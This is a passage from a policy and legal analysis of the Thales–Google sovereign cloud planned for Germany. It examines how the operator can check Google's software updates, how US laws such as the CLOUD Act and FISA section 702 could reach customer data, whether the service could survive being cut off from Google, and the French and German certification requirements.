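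The operator could get help more safely by removing personal details from a log before sending it, or by reproducing the crash with invented data and sending the result. Both are slower, and an intermittent fault may be impossible to reproduce. Google would reply with advice or a patch, and the patch would go through the same review as any other.

The design lets the operator stop any of these transfers, but it doesn't determine which ones the operator will allow. Thales and Google have not published a list of data that may leave, or said whether the customer has to consent first. They also haven't said whether a Google engineer may watch a local employee's screen during a difficult repair. Screen sharing would arguably satisfy a ban on direct access while showing Google whatever the employee could see. These rules are worth including in a hospital's or ministry's contract.

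Google also loses its usual view of customers' activity. According to Google Cloud, the partner-operated cloud handles billing, and customers' consumption does not appear in Google's own console. If Google's fee depends on usage, it will presumably receive some totals, but the contract that would specify how detailed they are is unpublished.

### How much the operator can really check

S3NS updates an average of five million system components a year, or about 13,700 a day, according to Thales. To check them all by hand, each of the company's nearly 200 employees would have to review more than 100 components every working day. Thales does not define a component and may count the same program once for every server it runs on, which would mean far fewer distinct changes. Still, people can read only a small part of the code, and the operator has to rely on automated tools for the rest.

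Those tools should be good at catching accidents. Shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games, a faulty update to a widely used security product crashed millions of computers worldwide, as Strubel mentioned to the inquiry. A quarantine environment would probably have caught the fault, because the test machines would have crashed first. Comparing two versions of a program can also reveal that the new one opens an unexpected connection or requests more rights.

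A deliberate backdoor is much harder to find. A skilled programmer can make it look like an ordinary mistake and have it do nothing until a particular message arrives, so the program behaves normally in tests. Strubel said that if reading code revealed every vulnerability, cybersecurity would already be a solved problem.

The damage a hidden flaw could do depends on where it is. A flaw in the software that separates virtual machines might let an attacker rent one machine and read the memory of others on the same server. A flaw in the encryption software might produce keys that are easy to guess, with no visible change for the customer. The attacker would then have to get the data out. The Boundary Proxy blocks the obvious route back to Google, but someone who can connect to the platform as a customer could copy the data out over the internet.

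The separation therefore gives strong protection against Google administrators looking at customers' data, whether on their own initiative or on Google's orders, but weaker protection against malicious code in an update. Planting such code would be much riskier for Google than ordering an administrator to look at data, because French engineers might find it and the discovery could ruin the company's cloud business well beyond Europe.

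Google might not know about the flaw. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that attackers increasingly go through suppliers, citing Axios, an open-source component that attackers had compromised from within its development community. Google's software could bring such a component into the platform, but a purely European cloud's software could also contain one.

S3NS could use AI models to review far more of Google's code than its staff could read, although attackers can use them to find flaws in the same software. Strubel said that these models were getting better at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and that certification would have to take this into account. Access to the best models may matter, and in April 2026 ANSSI had no access to Mythos, the Anthropic model that the inquiry had asked about.

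Few people outside the partnership have inspected any of this. The main exception is ANSSI, which examined PREMI3NS before qualifying it and provides the strongest evidence. Strubel confirmed under oath that the French reviewers have the source code. However, he was partly defending his own agency's decision, and the French state is Thales's largest shareholder.

His testimony is good evidence that S3NS can check what Google sends, but it doesn't establish how much S3NS reads, what it has found or whether it has ever refused an update. S3NS has not released figures that would show this. The other accounts are less independent. Wavestone wrote its guide with both partners. Patience, an industry analyst, reports that Google's personnel have no access to PREMI3NS, but his article follows a summit where executives of S3NS, Google and Thales made their case. His firm also discloses that it works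 with many technology companies.

Germany has no comparable evidence yet. The new operator could train its own reviewers or rely on the checks that S3NS already performs, and the partners have not said which they intend. Sharing the work would be cheaper and might well produce better reviews, since people who can reverse-engineer Google's binaries are presumably scarce. But the German company would be leaving some of its most important security decisions to French colleagues, which fits poorly with the promise of full German control.

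### Recovery between France and Germany

The promised recovery between the two regions would matter most if something, such as a very long power failure, disabled all three sites that S3NS planned near Paris. A fire at one site should not stop the service.

To restart in another country, a customer would need its files, recent versions of its databases, its machine and network settings, a list of users and their rights, and its decryption keys. The separation between operators makes this harder. If each operator has its own root of trust, the German platform would not automatically accept an account or a key from S3NS. Customers could prepare by setting up accounts on both platforms and keeping their own copies of the keys. Thales could instead link the two identity systems, which would make recovery quicker but might also let an intruder move from one region to the other.

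Thales and Google have not explained which approach they will take, what the service will copy automatically and how often, or who will order the switch. Who orders it matters if the connection between the regions fails and nobody can tell whether the other region is still running, because two live copies of a patient database could then accept different changes.

The company that runs a region would presumably control the copies stored there. A German customer with a backup in France would have to trust S3NS as well as the German company. Patience estimates that Google owns about 20% of S3NS. The customer could reduce its reliance on S3NS by encrypting the backup and keeping the key elsewhere, but to run its systems in France, it would have to supply the key.

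The two regions are due to run the same software from the same supplier, so a bad update that passed the tests could bring down both at once. The operators could reduce this risk by updating one region first, but known flaws would then stay unfixed for longer in the other.

SecNumCloud requires S3NS to have its own continuity and recovery measures, but that is evidence only about the French service. Neither partner has reported a successful recovery from one country to the other. A convincing trial would involve switching off a working application in one region, restarting it in the other with its users and keys, and publishing the recovery time and the amount of data lost.

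## Whether United States law can reach the data

Thales and Google's promise that Google would have no customer data to hand over depends partly on American law. American courts have long ordered companies to produce records stored abroad, and they look mainly at who controls the records. If Google cannot access data on the German platform, an order to Google should produce little. But American investigators could also seek the data from the German operator or its French owner, and the law treats each differently.

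### What the CLOUD Act requires

Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) argue in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"* that the CLOUD Act mostly confirmed powers that courts already recognised. In one case they discuss, from the early 1980s, American investigators following drug money subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign secrecy laws forbade it to produce them, but a court held it in contempt and an appeals court upheld the order.

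Customers' emails were a harder case than a bank's own records. Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law on access to electronic communications, did not extend to them. At least five other federal courts disagreed. Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. That February, the FBI could not get emails that Google stored abroad for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. It obtained a new warrant in April, after the Act took effect.

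The U.S. Code section *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* requires providers of communication or cloud services to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is located. Congress did not define these words. According to a legal opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for the German interior ministry in early 2025, some American courts ask whether the provider has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it is able to do so in practice.

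Hemmings and colleagues rate a company's control over data on two scales, one legal and one day-to-day. Complete control of either kind would probably be enough for a court to order disclosure, while a company with neither would probably be safe from such an order. They offer this as a rough description of how courts have behaved, not as a formula. Control in this American sense differs from the GDPR's "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A cloud company may be only a hospital's contractor under European law and still control the hospital's data under American law.

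Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators still need a warrant, a subpoena or another kind of court order to obtain the contents of stored communications and files. Critics often describe the Act as if it let agencies take whatever they liked, and Sophie in 't Veld, then a member of the European Parliament, wrote incorrectly that it gave Americans "direct access to European databases". *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the disclosure rules, requires a warrant for the contents of communications stored for 180 days or less, which investigators can get only by showing a judge probable cause. For older contents and files in a cloud service, they can also use a subpoena or another kind of court order if they notify the customer, though they may be able to delay the notice. In practice, the Justice Department has sought warrants for stored communications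 in its own prosecutions since an appeals ruling in 2010.

The powers are still broad. The Swiss federal administration's *Bericht zum US Cloud Act* describes the law as a tool against serious crime, which was Congress's stated reason for passing it, but the disclosure rules set no minimum level of seriousness for the crime. Investigators with a warrant don't have to tell the customer. A provider may also voluntarily disclose a customer's data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

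A provider can contest an order by arguing that it doesn't control the data or, for some orders, that the request is unusually large or burdensome. The CLOUD Act added an objection based on foreign law, which a provider must normally raise within 14 days. A provider can use this objection only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and if disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. By early 2025, only the United Kingdom and Australia had signed one, according to the Cologne opinion.

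The Cologne lawyers go too far in inferring that German companies have no legal protection against such orders. Congress expressly preserved comity, the older practice by which American judges weigh a foreign country's laws and interests before enforcing an order. Comity offers providers only limited protection, however. In a 1968 case, First National City Bank told an appeals court that handing over records would expose it to civil claims in Germany. The court weighed both countries' interests, the hardship to the bank and other factors, and ordered the bank to hand over the records because doing so was not a crime in Germany.

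### The foreign-intelligence power

The CLOUD Act serves police and prosecutors. American intelligence agencies have relied on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them require providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of information they want and how the agencies will collect it. A special court reviews the certification in secret once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The agencies then send directives to providers. Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

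The agencies may seek information on terrorism and espionage, but also anything related to the conduct of American foreign affairs. The Cologne lawyers think this hardly limits them. Still, an intelligence agency would have little reason to want an ordinary patient's record, though it might well want a minister's.

A provider can challenge a section 702 directive, and at least one has won. In 2022, the special court agreed with an unnamed cloud data centre company that section 702 did not cover companies like it. Congress then widened the law in 2024 to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications. Unlike the CLOUD Act, section 702 does not let a provider object on the basis of foreign law.

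Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026, but existing directives stay valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The special court reportedly approved the last one-year certification in March, so the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The Trump administration wants Congress to restore the power before the new Democratic majority arrives in January and can add stricter limits, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). In mid-November, it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include it.

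The main reform under discussion, a warrant requirement for searching Americans' communications, would do little for German patients. They would gain more if Congress did nothing, because the agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

In either case, Executive Order 12333, a presidential order of 1981, would still let the National Security Agency collect data abroad without any provider's help, partly by exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications infrastructure. A wholly European provider is just as legitimate a target under the order and has to rely on good security for protection.

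### What Article 48 of the GDPR forbids

European law restricts how a company in Europe may respond to an American court order, though it cannot prevent a judge from issuing one. Article 48 of the GDPR allows a foreign court's order for personal data to be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one country's authorities ask another's to obtain evidence for them. An American judge's order does not satisfy Article 48 by itself, although AWP described the conflict as one over disclosure without a judge's order.

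In a brief to the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, the European Commission pointed to two exceptions in Article 49. A company may transfer data for an important public interest recognised by European or national law, and fighting serious crime can qualify. It may also transfer data for a compelling interest of its own, which could include avoiding legal action abroad. This second kind of transfer must be a one-off that affects few people, and the company must provide safeguards and inform the data protection authority. The Commission said that both exceptions would be interpreted strictly. Because of them, Article 48 gives a company a strong reason to refuse an American order but does not ban transfers absolutely.

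The GDPR covers only personal data, so it would not protect a stock exchange operator's source code. A hospital record has extra protection because Germany's criminal code punishes doctors, and contractors who assist them, for disclosing patients' secrets. The threat of criminal punishment could matter in an American court, since the bank in the 1968 case lost partly because it faced none in Germany.

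### An order served on Google

Suppose American investigators serve Google with an order for the record of a patient at a German hospital that uses the Thales platform. As an American company, Google has to respond, but it could answer that it does not hold the record, cannot log in to the machines that store it, and has no right to demand it from the operator. If all of that is true, Google has neither legal nor day-to-day control of the record. According to Hemmings and colleagues, a court would then be unlikely to order disclosure, and the investigators would have to approach a company that does have control.

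The unpublished contract could weaken Google's answer. In 1959, an appeals court held that a bank officer who could have a branch's records sent to head office for any business purpose had enough control over them to do the same for the government. If the contract obliges the operator to send Google fault reports on request, prosecutors could argue that Google has a right to whatever those reports contain. Their case would be weaker if the operator can refuse, as the partners say it can. Google also probably owns no shares in the German company, which would help its position because it could not instruct the managers as an owner could.

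An American order would cover data that Google already possesses, such as a memory dump from the operator that includes the patient's record, although the GDPR restricts the operator from sending such a file to the United States. An order could also cover old copies, so a hospital that moves to the Thales platform from Google's ordinary cloud should make sure that Google has deleted its data there. Once American investigators ask, Google must preserve the data it still has for 90 days while they seek an order, and for another 90 if they renew the request.

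A more aggressive government might want Google to tamper with a software update. The disclosure rules in the U.S. Code cover preserving and handing over data and do not mention altering software. Section 702 directives are less clear because they can require a provider's assistance. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor the Cologne lawyers discuss whether that assistance could include changing software for a cloud that another company runs.

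### An order served on the German operator

The German company is the obvious source for the record, because it is to run the machines and should be able to decrypt the data and produce a readable copy. The CLOUD Act allows for the possibility of orders to foreign providers, since its rules on objections expressly mention them. But an American court can bind the German company only if the court has jurisdiction over it, which depends on the company's contacts with the United States.

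A small amount of American business can be enough to give American courts jurisdiction over a foreign company. The Cologne opinion cites the case of Scrutinizer, a German IT company with no office, staff or sales network in the United States. Between 2014 and 2017, it gained 156 American customers through its English-language website, and a court held that it should have expected to be sued there. The opinion attributes this decision to the Supreme Court, but its footnote shows that it came from a federal appeals court, so the decision carries less authority than the opinion suggests.

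Scrutinizer's American sales gave the court jurisdiction only over disputes connected with those sales, and a German patient's record would normally have no such connection. If the Thales company sells only to customers in Germany, it should have a good argument that American courts cannot order it to do anything. Accepting American customers would weaken that argument. The partners also hope to attract German multinationals, and serving those companies' American offices might weaken it too.

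Even if a court claimed jurisdiction, it would need a way to enforce its order. The Cologne lawyers find it hard to imagine effective sanctions under section 702 against a company with no connection to the United States. The German company would also have strong reasons to refuse, because handing over the record on the basis of the American order alone would generally violate Article 48 and might be a crime under German law. It could refer the investigators to the German authorities, who can obtain the record lawfully under a legal assistance treaty. The Americans might still get the record this way, but only with Germany's agreement.

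### An order served on Thales

Thales is harder to shield from United States law than its German company because it does business in the United States. An American court can threaten that business with fines, whereas the German company may have no business or assets there. How much power the court has over Thales depends on which part of the group investigators approach.

An American subsidiary would have to respond to an order, but it probably could not produce the record, because subsidiaries do not normally have authority over their parents or sister companies abroad. The Cologne lawyers conclude that a parent company generally controls its subsidiaries' data, but they consider it less clear whether an order to a subsidiary extends to the rest of its group.

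The investigators could instead approach the French parent. Owning an American subsidiary does not by itself place a foreign parent under American courts for every purpose. In 2014, the Supreme Court refused to let an Argentine citizen sue Daimler in California over events in Argentina, although a Daimler subsidiary's cars were sold in California. An American branch of the parent would be riskier. The Bank of Nova Scotia was also a foreign company with records in third countries, and its Miami branch was enough for an American court to order it to produce them.

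If a US court did accept jurisdiction over Thales, the group's full ownership of the German company would weaken its position. The Cologne lawyers' reasoning concerns American parent companies, but it depends on a parent's power to make its subsidiary hand over data, which a French parent can also have. Thales's position would be weaker still if the group, rather than the German company, held the platform's keys, because it would then have day-to-day control as well as ownership.

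Thales would have several defences:

- The CLOUD Act binds cloud providers, and Thales could say that its German company is the provider.
- Prosecutors could try an ordinary subpoena instead, as they did with the Bank of Nova Scotia. Thales could reply that the bank's branches were not separate companies, and that the bank had to produce its own business records, not its customers' private files.
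- It could also ask the court to weigh the GDPR and German criminal law, since the patient, the hospital and the employees who would have to act are all in Europe.

The German managers could refuse an instruction from Paris that broke German law. In an ordinary criminal case, American investigators would probably find it easier to ask Germany for help.

These are good defences, but they fall short of the protection from "any extraterritorial reach" that Ruffner of Thales promised. An American court has much less basis for demanding data from a provider without corporate ties outside Europe, which is how Scaleway describes itself. Customers who worry mainly about American law therefore have a reason to prefer such a provider, even if they accept that the Thales platform keeps Google from accessing their data.

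### What encryption changes

Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that encryption does not protect data from the CLOUD Act. He is right whenever the company that receives the order can also decrypt the data. The machines in Google's ordinary cloud need the hospital's key to process a record, so a court that considers practical ability might well find that Google can obtain a readable copy.

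When a European operator holds the encryption keys on its own machines, an order to Google yields neither the data nor the means to read it. But most of that protection comes from the separation between the companies. Encryption adds nothing against an order to the operator, which can decrypt the data, and little against an order to Thales if the court decides that Thales can make the operator decrypt it.

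Encryption would protect the record's contents against all three orders if the hospital encrypted the record before uploading it and never shared the key. Google, Thales and the operator could then hand over only unreadable data, plus the account details and connection records that encryption does not hide. This works for archives and backups, as long as the hospital doesn't lose the key. It doesn't work for a database the platform has to search or for records an AI model has to read, and those uses are the main reasons to buy a hyperscale cloud.

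### The legal opinions and the missing test case

The interior ministry also asked the Cologne lawyers whether an American provider could avoid disclosure by locking itself out of its own cloud. This is the closest they come to discussing the Thales arrangement. They thought a provider that stores only encrypted data and cannot decrypt it would probably not have possession, custody or control of the data. But they doubted this would end its legal problems, because American courts can punish a company for failing to preserve evidence it knew, or should have known, would be relevant to a case. A provider that regularly receives orders might therefore have to keep data available.

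That doubt applies less to Google in Germany. The Cologne lawyers were writing about an American company that runs a cloud and then gives up its access. Google would only supply the software and should never have had the data, so it probably would have had no evidence to preserve. This is an inference, because the opinion does not cover a European operator that runs licensed American software.

Hemmings and colleagues are somewhat more reassuring than the Cologne lawyers. They note that courts generally demand more from the parties to a case than from outsiders, because outsiders have less reason to hide evidence. A cloud provider is usually an outsider. Their approach supports Google's position, since Google should have little legal or practical control over the data. It helps Thales less, because complete legal control would probably be enough for a US court to demand the data, even if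 Thales never touched it.

German data protection authorities had earlier commissioned an opinion from the American law professor Stephen Vladeck. When they published it in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Experten-Gutachten zu U.S.-Überwachungsgesetzen* (2022), they warned that many arrangements involving American service providers could be problematic under data protection law. The two opinions are not independent, because the Cologne lawyers cite Vladeck repeatedly on section 702, including on whether foreign companies could face sanctions. Vladeck wrote before Congress widened the law in 2024.

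BITMi, an association of medium-sized German IT companies, took the Cologne opinion as proof that data held by American companies' European subsidiaries is unsafe. *Data sovereignty with cloud software*, a page on the vendor site SaaS.de, reports that BITMi recommended providers that are based, managed and owned in Europe. The Thales company should meet all three conditions. But meeting them does not guarantee safety, because the Cologne lawyers also found that European companies can come under American jurisdiction through their own business in the United States.

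Strubel told the French inquiry that protection from extraterritorial law has to be all or nothing. American courts are unlikely to provide that certainty in advance, because they judge control and jurisdiction on the facts of each case. The Cologne opinion cites no decision about a European operator running licensed American cloud software. Its main cases concern branches, subsidiaries and sales through a website, so the Thales arrangement was probably untested in court at the time of the opinion. A ruling under section 702 might not become public, because the court that hears such disputes sits in secret. The published decisions in the 2022 case still have the data centre's name blacked out.

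## Whether the service could survive a cut-off from Google

The United States could order Google to stop supplying the company that runs the cloud, which could harm a customer such as a German hospital even if the US never saw its data. Google could also stop for its own reasons, such as a dispute over fees. It could shut the platform down remotely, stop providing updates or new hardware, or withdraw licences and AI models. The platform's design protects customers well against a remote shutdown, but much less well against the other measures.

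### What each kind of cut-off would stop

Google's engineers could shut the platform down from outside only by logging in to it or sending a command that its machines accept. Neither should work, because the operator controls the accounts, the root keys and the Boundary Proxy. In Thales's account of the French service, Vuillard of S3NS said that Google had helped S3NS break "all possible dependencies" on the rest of Google's systems. The platform could still fail because of a dependency that nobody noticed, such as a program that stops when it cannot reach a server at Google. An earlier update could also contain a hidden shutdown command, though planting one would be as risky for Google as planting any other backdoor.

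The operator can use the Boundary Proxy to refuse Google's software, but nothing in the design can make Google keep sending updates. After a cut-off, the operator would have only the last version it approved and would need to write its own patches. S3NS has access to the source code, which this would require, but it may lack the tools to compile the code or the right to change it. Thales and Google have not published what their licence allows.

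If hardware supplies stopped, the existing machines would keep running. But S3NS planned to buy its servers from Google, which designs many of its own, so some replacement parts may not be available elsewhere. For AI work, PREMI3NS uses H100 processors from the American company Nvidia, according to Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty*. Spare parts would allow repairs to continue for a while, but neither partner has said how many the German operator will keep.

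Losing a licence could cause a technical or a legal problem. Some software checks for a valid licence and stops without one, which a trial disconnection should reveal. Other software would keep running, but the operator would lose the legal right to use it. The operator therefore needs a contract that lets it continue using the software after Google leaves, and nobody outside the partnership knows whether it has one. A German court might be sympathetic to the operator if an American order had forced Google out, but a hospital using the service would not want to rely on that.

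Google Cloud says customers can run AI models on processors inside the Dedicated platform. If the licence allowed it, a model whose files were already there could keep working after a cut-off, though it would slowly fall behind newer ones. A model that runs in Google's ordinary cloud would stop working at once.

### Export controls, sanctions and the precedents

The US government has two main legal tools for ordering a cut-off. The first, export controls, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain American goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States, so they can also cover a French company's transfer of it to a German one. Most ordinary commercial technology can go to Germany without a licence, but the department can change the rules for a product or put an individual company on a restricted list.

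US sanctions are based mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can freeze the American assets of a person or organisation and forbid Americans to do business with them.

Both tools forbid people from supplying or dealing with someone. They don't give US officials a way to switch off a server in Germany, and software the operator already holds would generally keep working. Strubel nevertheless told the Assemblée nationale inquiry, without giving an example, that the risks from foreign laws, including a shutdown through export controls, were not theoretical and that others were already using such laws "against us".

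The usual example of a cut-off is the International Criminal Court. In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and had been in contact with it throughout the process that ended in the sanctioned official's disconnection. Khan lost access, but people still dispute who made the decision and whether it amounted to a cut-off of the court.

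People still repeat the broader version of the story. In a Reuters report of November 2026 on the French site Boursorama, Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic, who is responsible for sovereignty at T-Systems, cited the court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services as a reason for customers' concern. T-Systems sells sovereign clouds, and if Microsoft's account is right, she overstated what happened.

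On the Thales platform, Google could not have closed Khan's account, at least at first, as Microsoft could when it ran the email service, because Google would have no accounts to close. But under many American sanctions orders, anyone who gives a sanctioned person material help risks penalties, and Thales does business in the United States. Thales might then come under pressure to drop the customer, even if its platform were completely separate from Google.

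Knackfuss-Nikolic also mentioned restrictions on exporting some AI models. Reuters didn't specify which models or when. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule, so she may have meant a later measure. Either way, a government that can restrict exports of weights can stop a European operator from receiving the next model, but it can't easily remove one already on the operator's machines.

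A 2019 case is closer to what Thales would face because it involved Google and export controls. The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its restricted list, and Google stopped supplying its own apps for new Huawei phones. Existing phones kept working, and the Commerce Department temporarily allowed Google to keep updating them. Huawei could still use the open-source part of Android, Google's phone system, but it lost the proprietary part. A similar loss would matter for Thales because most of its platform's value is in proprietary software.

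### Why Strubel is both confident and worried

Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the SecNumCloud model gives a solid guarantee against a kill switch ordered by foreign authorities. But he also said that the situation would quickly become untenable if Europe lost its updates tomorrow, and that nobody has a solution to a general loss of American or Chinese technology.

The two statements are compatible. SecNumCloud keeps the supplier away from the machines, so the supplier can't shut them down. But it can't oblige the supplier to keep working for the operator. The supplier could still withhold patches, and the software would become less safe as people discovered flaws in it.

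Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Strubel how long a service could run without updates. He answered that security deteriorates rapidly in any type of cloud, but did not say how long a service could run.

### What the BSI wants providers to prepare

The BSI's C3A catalogue includes an auditable criterion on disconnection. A provider must be able to cut its links to the non-European supplier and keep the service running without loss of availability, integrity, authenticity or confidentiality. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* reports that the provider must also document the procedure and test it at least once a year. The provider doesn't have to cut customers' own connections, according to arc42's *C3A*, a summary on a software quality website. For the Thales platform, the test would presumably mean closing the Boundary Proxy and checking whether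 the service still works properly.

How hard it would be to survive a cut-off depends largely on how long it lasts. A missing patch would rarely matter over a weekend, but over a year the operator could hardly preserve confidentiality without writing its own patches. Souveraine.tech's *C3A, ou la défiance méthodique*, an anonymous and partly fictional essay about an imagined cut-off, puts the required period of disconnected operation at 90 days. That figure needs checking against the C3A catalogue itself. ScaleUp Technologies' *BSI C3A*, a more detailed summary by a German cloud provider, mentions 90 days only as the notice period for changes of ownership.

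C3A also covers repairs. According to ScaleUp, the provider must keep local backups of all the source code, no more than 24 hours old and in at least five versions, presumably so that it can go back to an older version if the newest is faulty. It must also have the build scripts and deployment tools needed to turn the code into working programs. Authorised staff must have permanent access to a development environment and be able to write and install emergency patches by themselves.

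With these criteria in mind, CISPE complained that medium-sized European companies lack the power to demand source code. According to heise online, the association said they also lack the resources to develop complex third-party software independently.

In SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), BSI vice president Thomas Caspers explained the agency's extensive requirements by saying that its scenarios assume a cloud must keep running at a minimum level for an extended period, even if the original provider or its supply chain drops out at short notice. That requires someone in Europe who can repair the software. Caspers also said that the BSI had drawn on its experience with Delos, the SAP and Microsoft project, which somewhat supports CISPE's suspicion that the criteria suit projects of that kind.

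CISPE's argument about bargaining power is weaker for providers that use open-source software, because they don't need anyone's permission to copy the code. ScaleUp, whose platform runs on the open-source system OpenStack, says it already meets the operational criteria and most of the technological ones. This claim is promotional but plausible. CISPE's argument about resources is stronger, because a small company can download millions of lines of code without employing anyone who could fix them.

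The German Thales company may be better placed than most to survive a cut-off. S3NS can already see Google's code and probably compiles the security-critical parts itself. The partners have not said whether the German operator will hold a complete daily copy of the code, or whether it could build the whole platform from that copy without Google.

### Whether anyone has tested a disconnection

Google Cloud describes the Dedicated platform as "fully autonomous" and says it would stay fully functional during a massive outage of the public cloud. That promise is useful, but it covers an outage, which normally ends within hours or days and after which Google's engineers return. No public figure has surfaced for how long PREMI3NS could run without Google, and no published disconnection test has surfaced either. S3NS may have run such tests privately, and a customer in Germany could reasonably ask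 for the results before signing.

Amazon Web Services has gone further in public, telling Reuters, in the report on Boursorama, that a test in October had shown its European Sovereign Cloud could run independently of any infrastructure outside the EU. The report doesn't give the length of the test. In April, Caspers had told heise online that operators would not be able to run offerings such as Amazon's completely decoupled "for years to come". Amazon's test doesn't prove him wrong, because a cloud can run for a while without outside machines and still need the people who write its software.

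LeMagIT's *S3NS ouvre une « région » en Allemagne, aussi pour la continuité d'activité* (2026) points out that Amazon also operates its own sovereign cloud, while Google and Microsoft have partners operate theirs. An American order could therefore reach the operator's parent company in Amazon's case. Thales has the better legal structure for surviving a shutdown ordered from abroad, but Amazon has offered more public evidence that its machines can run on their own.

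### A cut-off from the first day to the second year

Suppose a German hospital keeps its patient database on the platform. Without warning, the US government bars Google and other American companies from supplying either Thales cloud operator, and Google complies the same day.

The hospital should notice very little on the first day, because its database runs on machines in Germany, its staff log in through the operator's identity system, and the keys are local. Any trouble would come from forgotten dependencies on Google, which the operator would have to find without help from the engineers who wrote the program. If the operator had rehearsed the disconnection, it would probably have found the worst of them already.

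The first critical vulnerability could appear within days or weeks of a cut-off. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in April that the number of published vulnerabilities had grown by an average of 18% a year over five years. He put the total at 50,000 a year, or nearly 140 a day, across all software. Most would not affect the platform, but the operator would have to check each one.

After a cut-off, the operator's ability to fix a flaw would depend largely on where the flaw is. Google's virtual machines rely on KVM, an open-source part of the Linux operating system, and Linux developers would go on publishing fixes for it. The operator could adapt these fixes to Google's version and install them. A flaw in one of Google's own databases might have no public fix, and Google could repair its global cloud without the operator learning what had been wrong.

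Until the operator had a patch, it could switch off the affected feature or restrict who can connect. A hospital, for example, might close its database to everyone outside the building. Each of these measures would make the cloud a little less useful. The operator also can't switch off the software that separates one customer from another.

Writing patches for Google's code would require people who know it well, and LeMagIT reports that the German company will draw much of its staff from Thales Germany. Beckett (2026), an engineer who helped prepare an unnamed partner to operate Google's services, gives an idea of what they would have to learn. Google's playbooks, the instructions for dealing with faults, were written for readers who already knew the service, had the right tools and knew whom to ask for help. Nobody had a complete list of the tools that on-call engineers used. Even with Google's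 cooperation, it took months to work out what a partner needed just to run the software, which is easier than rewriting it.

AI could shorten the work considerably, because current models can find flaws and write much of the code to fix them. But the strongest models are American, and the same order might cut the operator off from them. Strubel said that making AI checks compulsory for software would create a dependence on whoever supplied the tools, though he thought European companies could soon become comparably good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. An operator worried about a cut-off should probably keep a capable model on its own machines, together with the source code.

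Hardware would become a problem more slowly. If the platform had 20,000 disks and 1% failed each year, it would need about 200 replacements a year, which Asian manufacturers could supply. A circuit board that only Google uses would be much harder to replace. The operator could take parts from less important machines and stop accepting new customers, so the platform would probably shrink long before it stopped. The shortage would affect AI services sooner, because demand for them is growing and the operator could not buy more Nvidia processors.

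The French region would be of little help as a backup, because its spare machines would run the same ageing software. If the American order covered only the German company, S3NS would still receive Google's updates, but passing them to Germany might break American export rules, and S3NS would risk losing its own updates.

By this stage the hospital would be trying to leave. Mark Neufurth, a public-sector strategist at the German cloud provider IONOS, told Reuters, in the report on Boursorama, that tendering and worries about migration often stretch public-sector projects over 12 to 24 months. An emergency would remove some of the paperwork, but every other customer would also be looking for space elsewhere. Even if the platform could last 90 days without Google, that might be only a fraction of the time its customers needed to move.

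### Whether European clouds would do better

European providers would face some of the same limits, because their clouds also contain some non-European technology and their servers generally use American-designed processors. Buying those processors from a factory in Asia would not necessarily avoid US export rules, which were extended in 2020 to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.

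Software makes a bigger difference. Markus Noga, the technical director of IONOS, told Reuters that the real value of a sovereign cloud is that it isn't subject to a kill switch and can continue "indefinitely". No provider can promise that if it can't replace worn-out processors. But a cloud built on open-source software would keep receiving fixes from developers around the world, and American export rules largely exempt code that anyone can download. The provider's engineers would also be used to compiling and changing the software themselves. A European provider that depends on VMware's proprietary software would be in much the same position as Thales.

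Open source would help most if a cut-off targeted only Google's sovereign clouds or Thales. In a general embargo on American technology, the hospital's office computers would also stop receiving Microsoft's updates, and its doctors might be unable to reach the patient database safely even if the cloud holding it worked perfectly.

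## What the French, German and EU sovereignty tests require

Thales intends the German service to meet France's SecNumCloud and Germany's C5 and C3A. The European Commission has its own test, which has so far covered only the French service. ANSSI decides who gets the SecNumCloud qualification, the BSI publishes the German criteria and leaves auditing to others, and the Commission grades bidders on information they supply. The tests also measure different things, so S3NS could obtain SecNumCloud in December 2025 and, four months later, receive the lowest level among the winners of a Commission tender.

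### SecNumCloud and its rules on foreign companies

The current rules are in version 3.2 of the standard, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), which mainly added protection against foreign law to older security requirements. A provider chooses which kinds of cloud service it wants to qualify and has to meet every requirement for them. Four rules matter most for a cloud that uses Google's software:

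- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- No single non-EU entity may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all of them together may hold no more than 39%. They may not have a veto or the power to appoint most of the provider's board.
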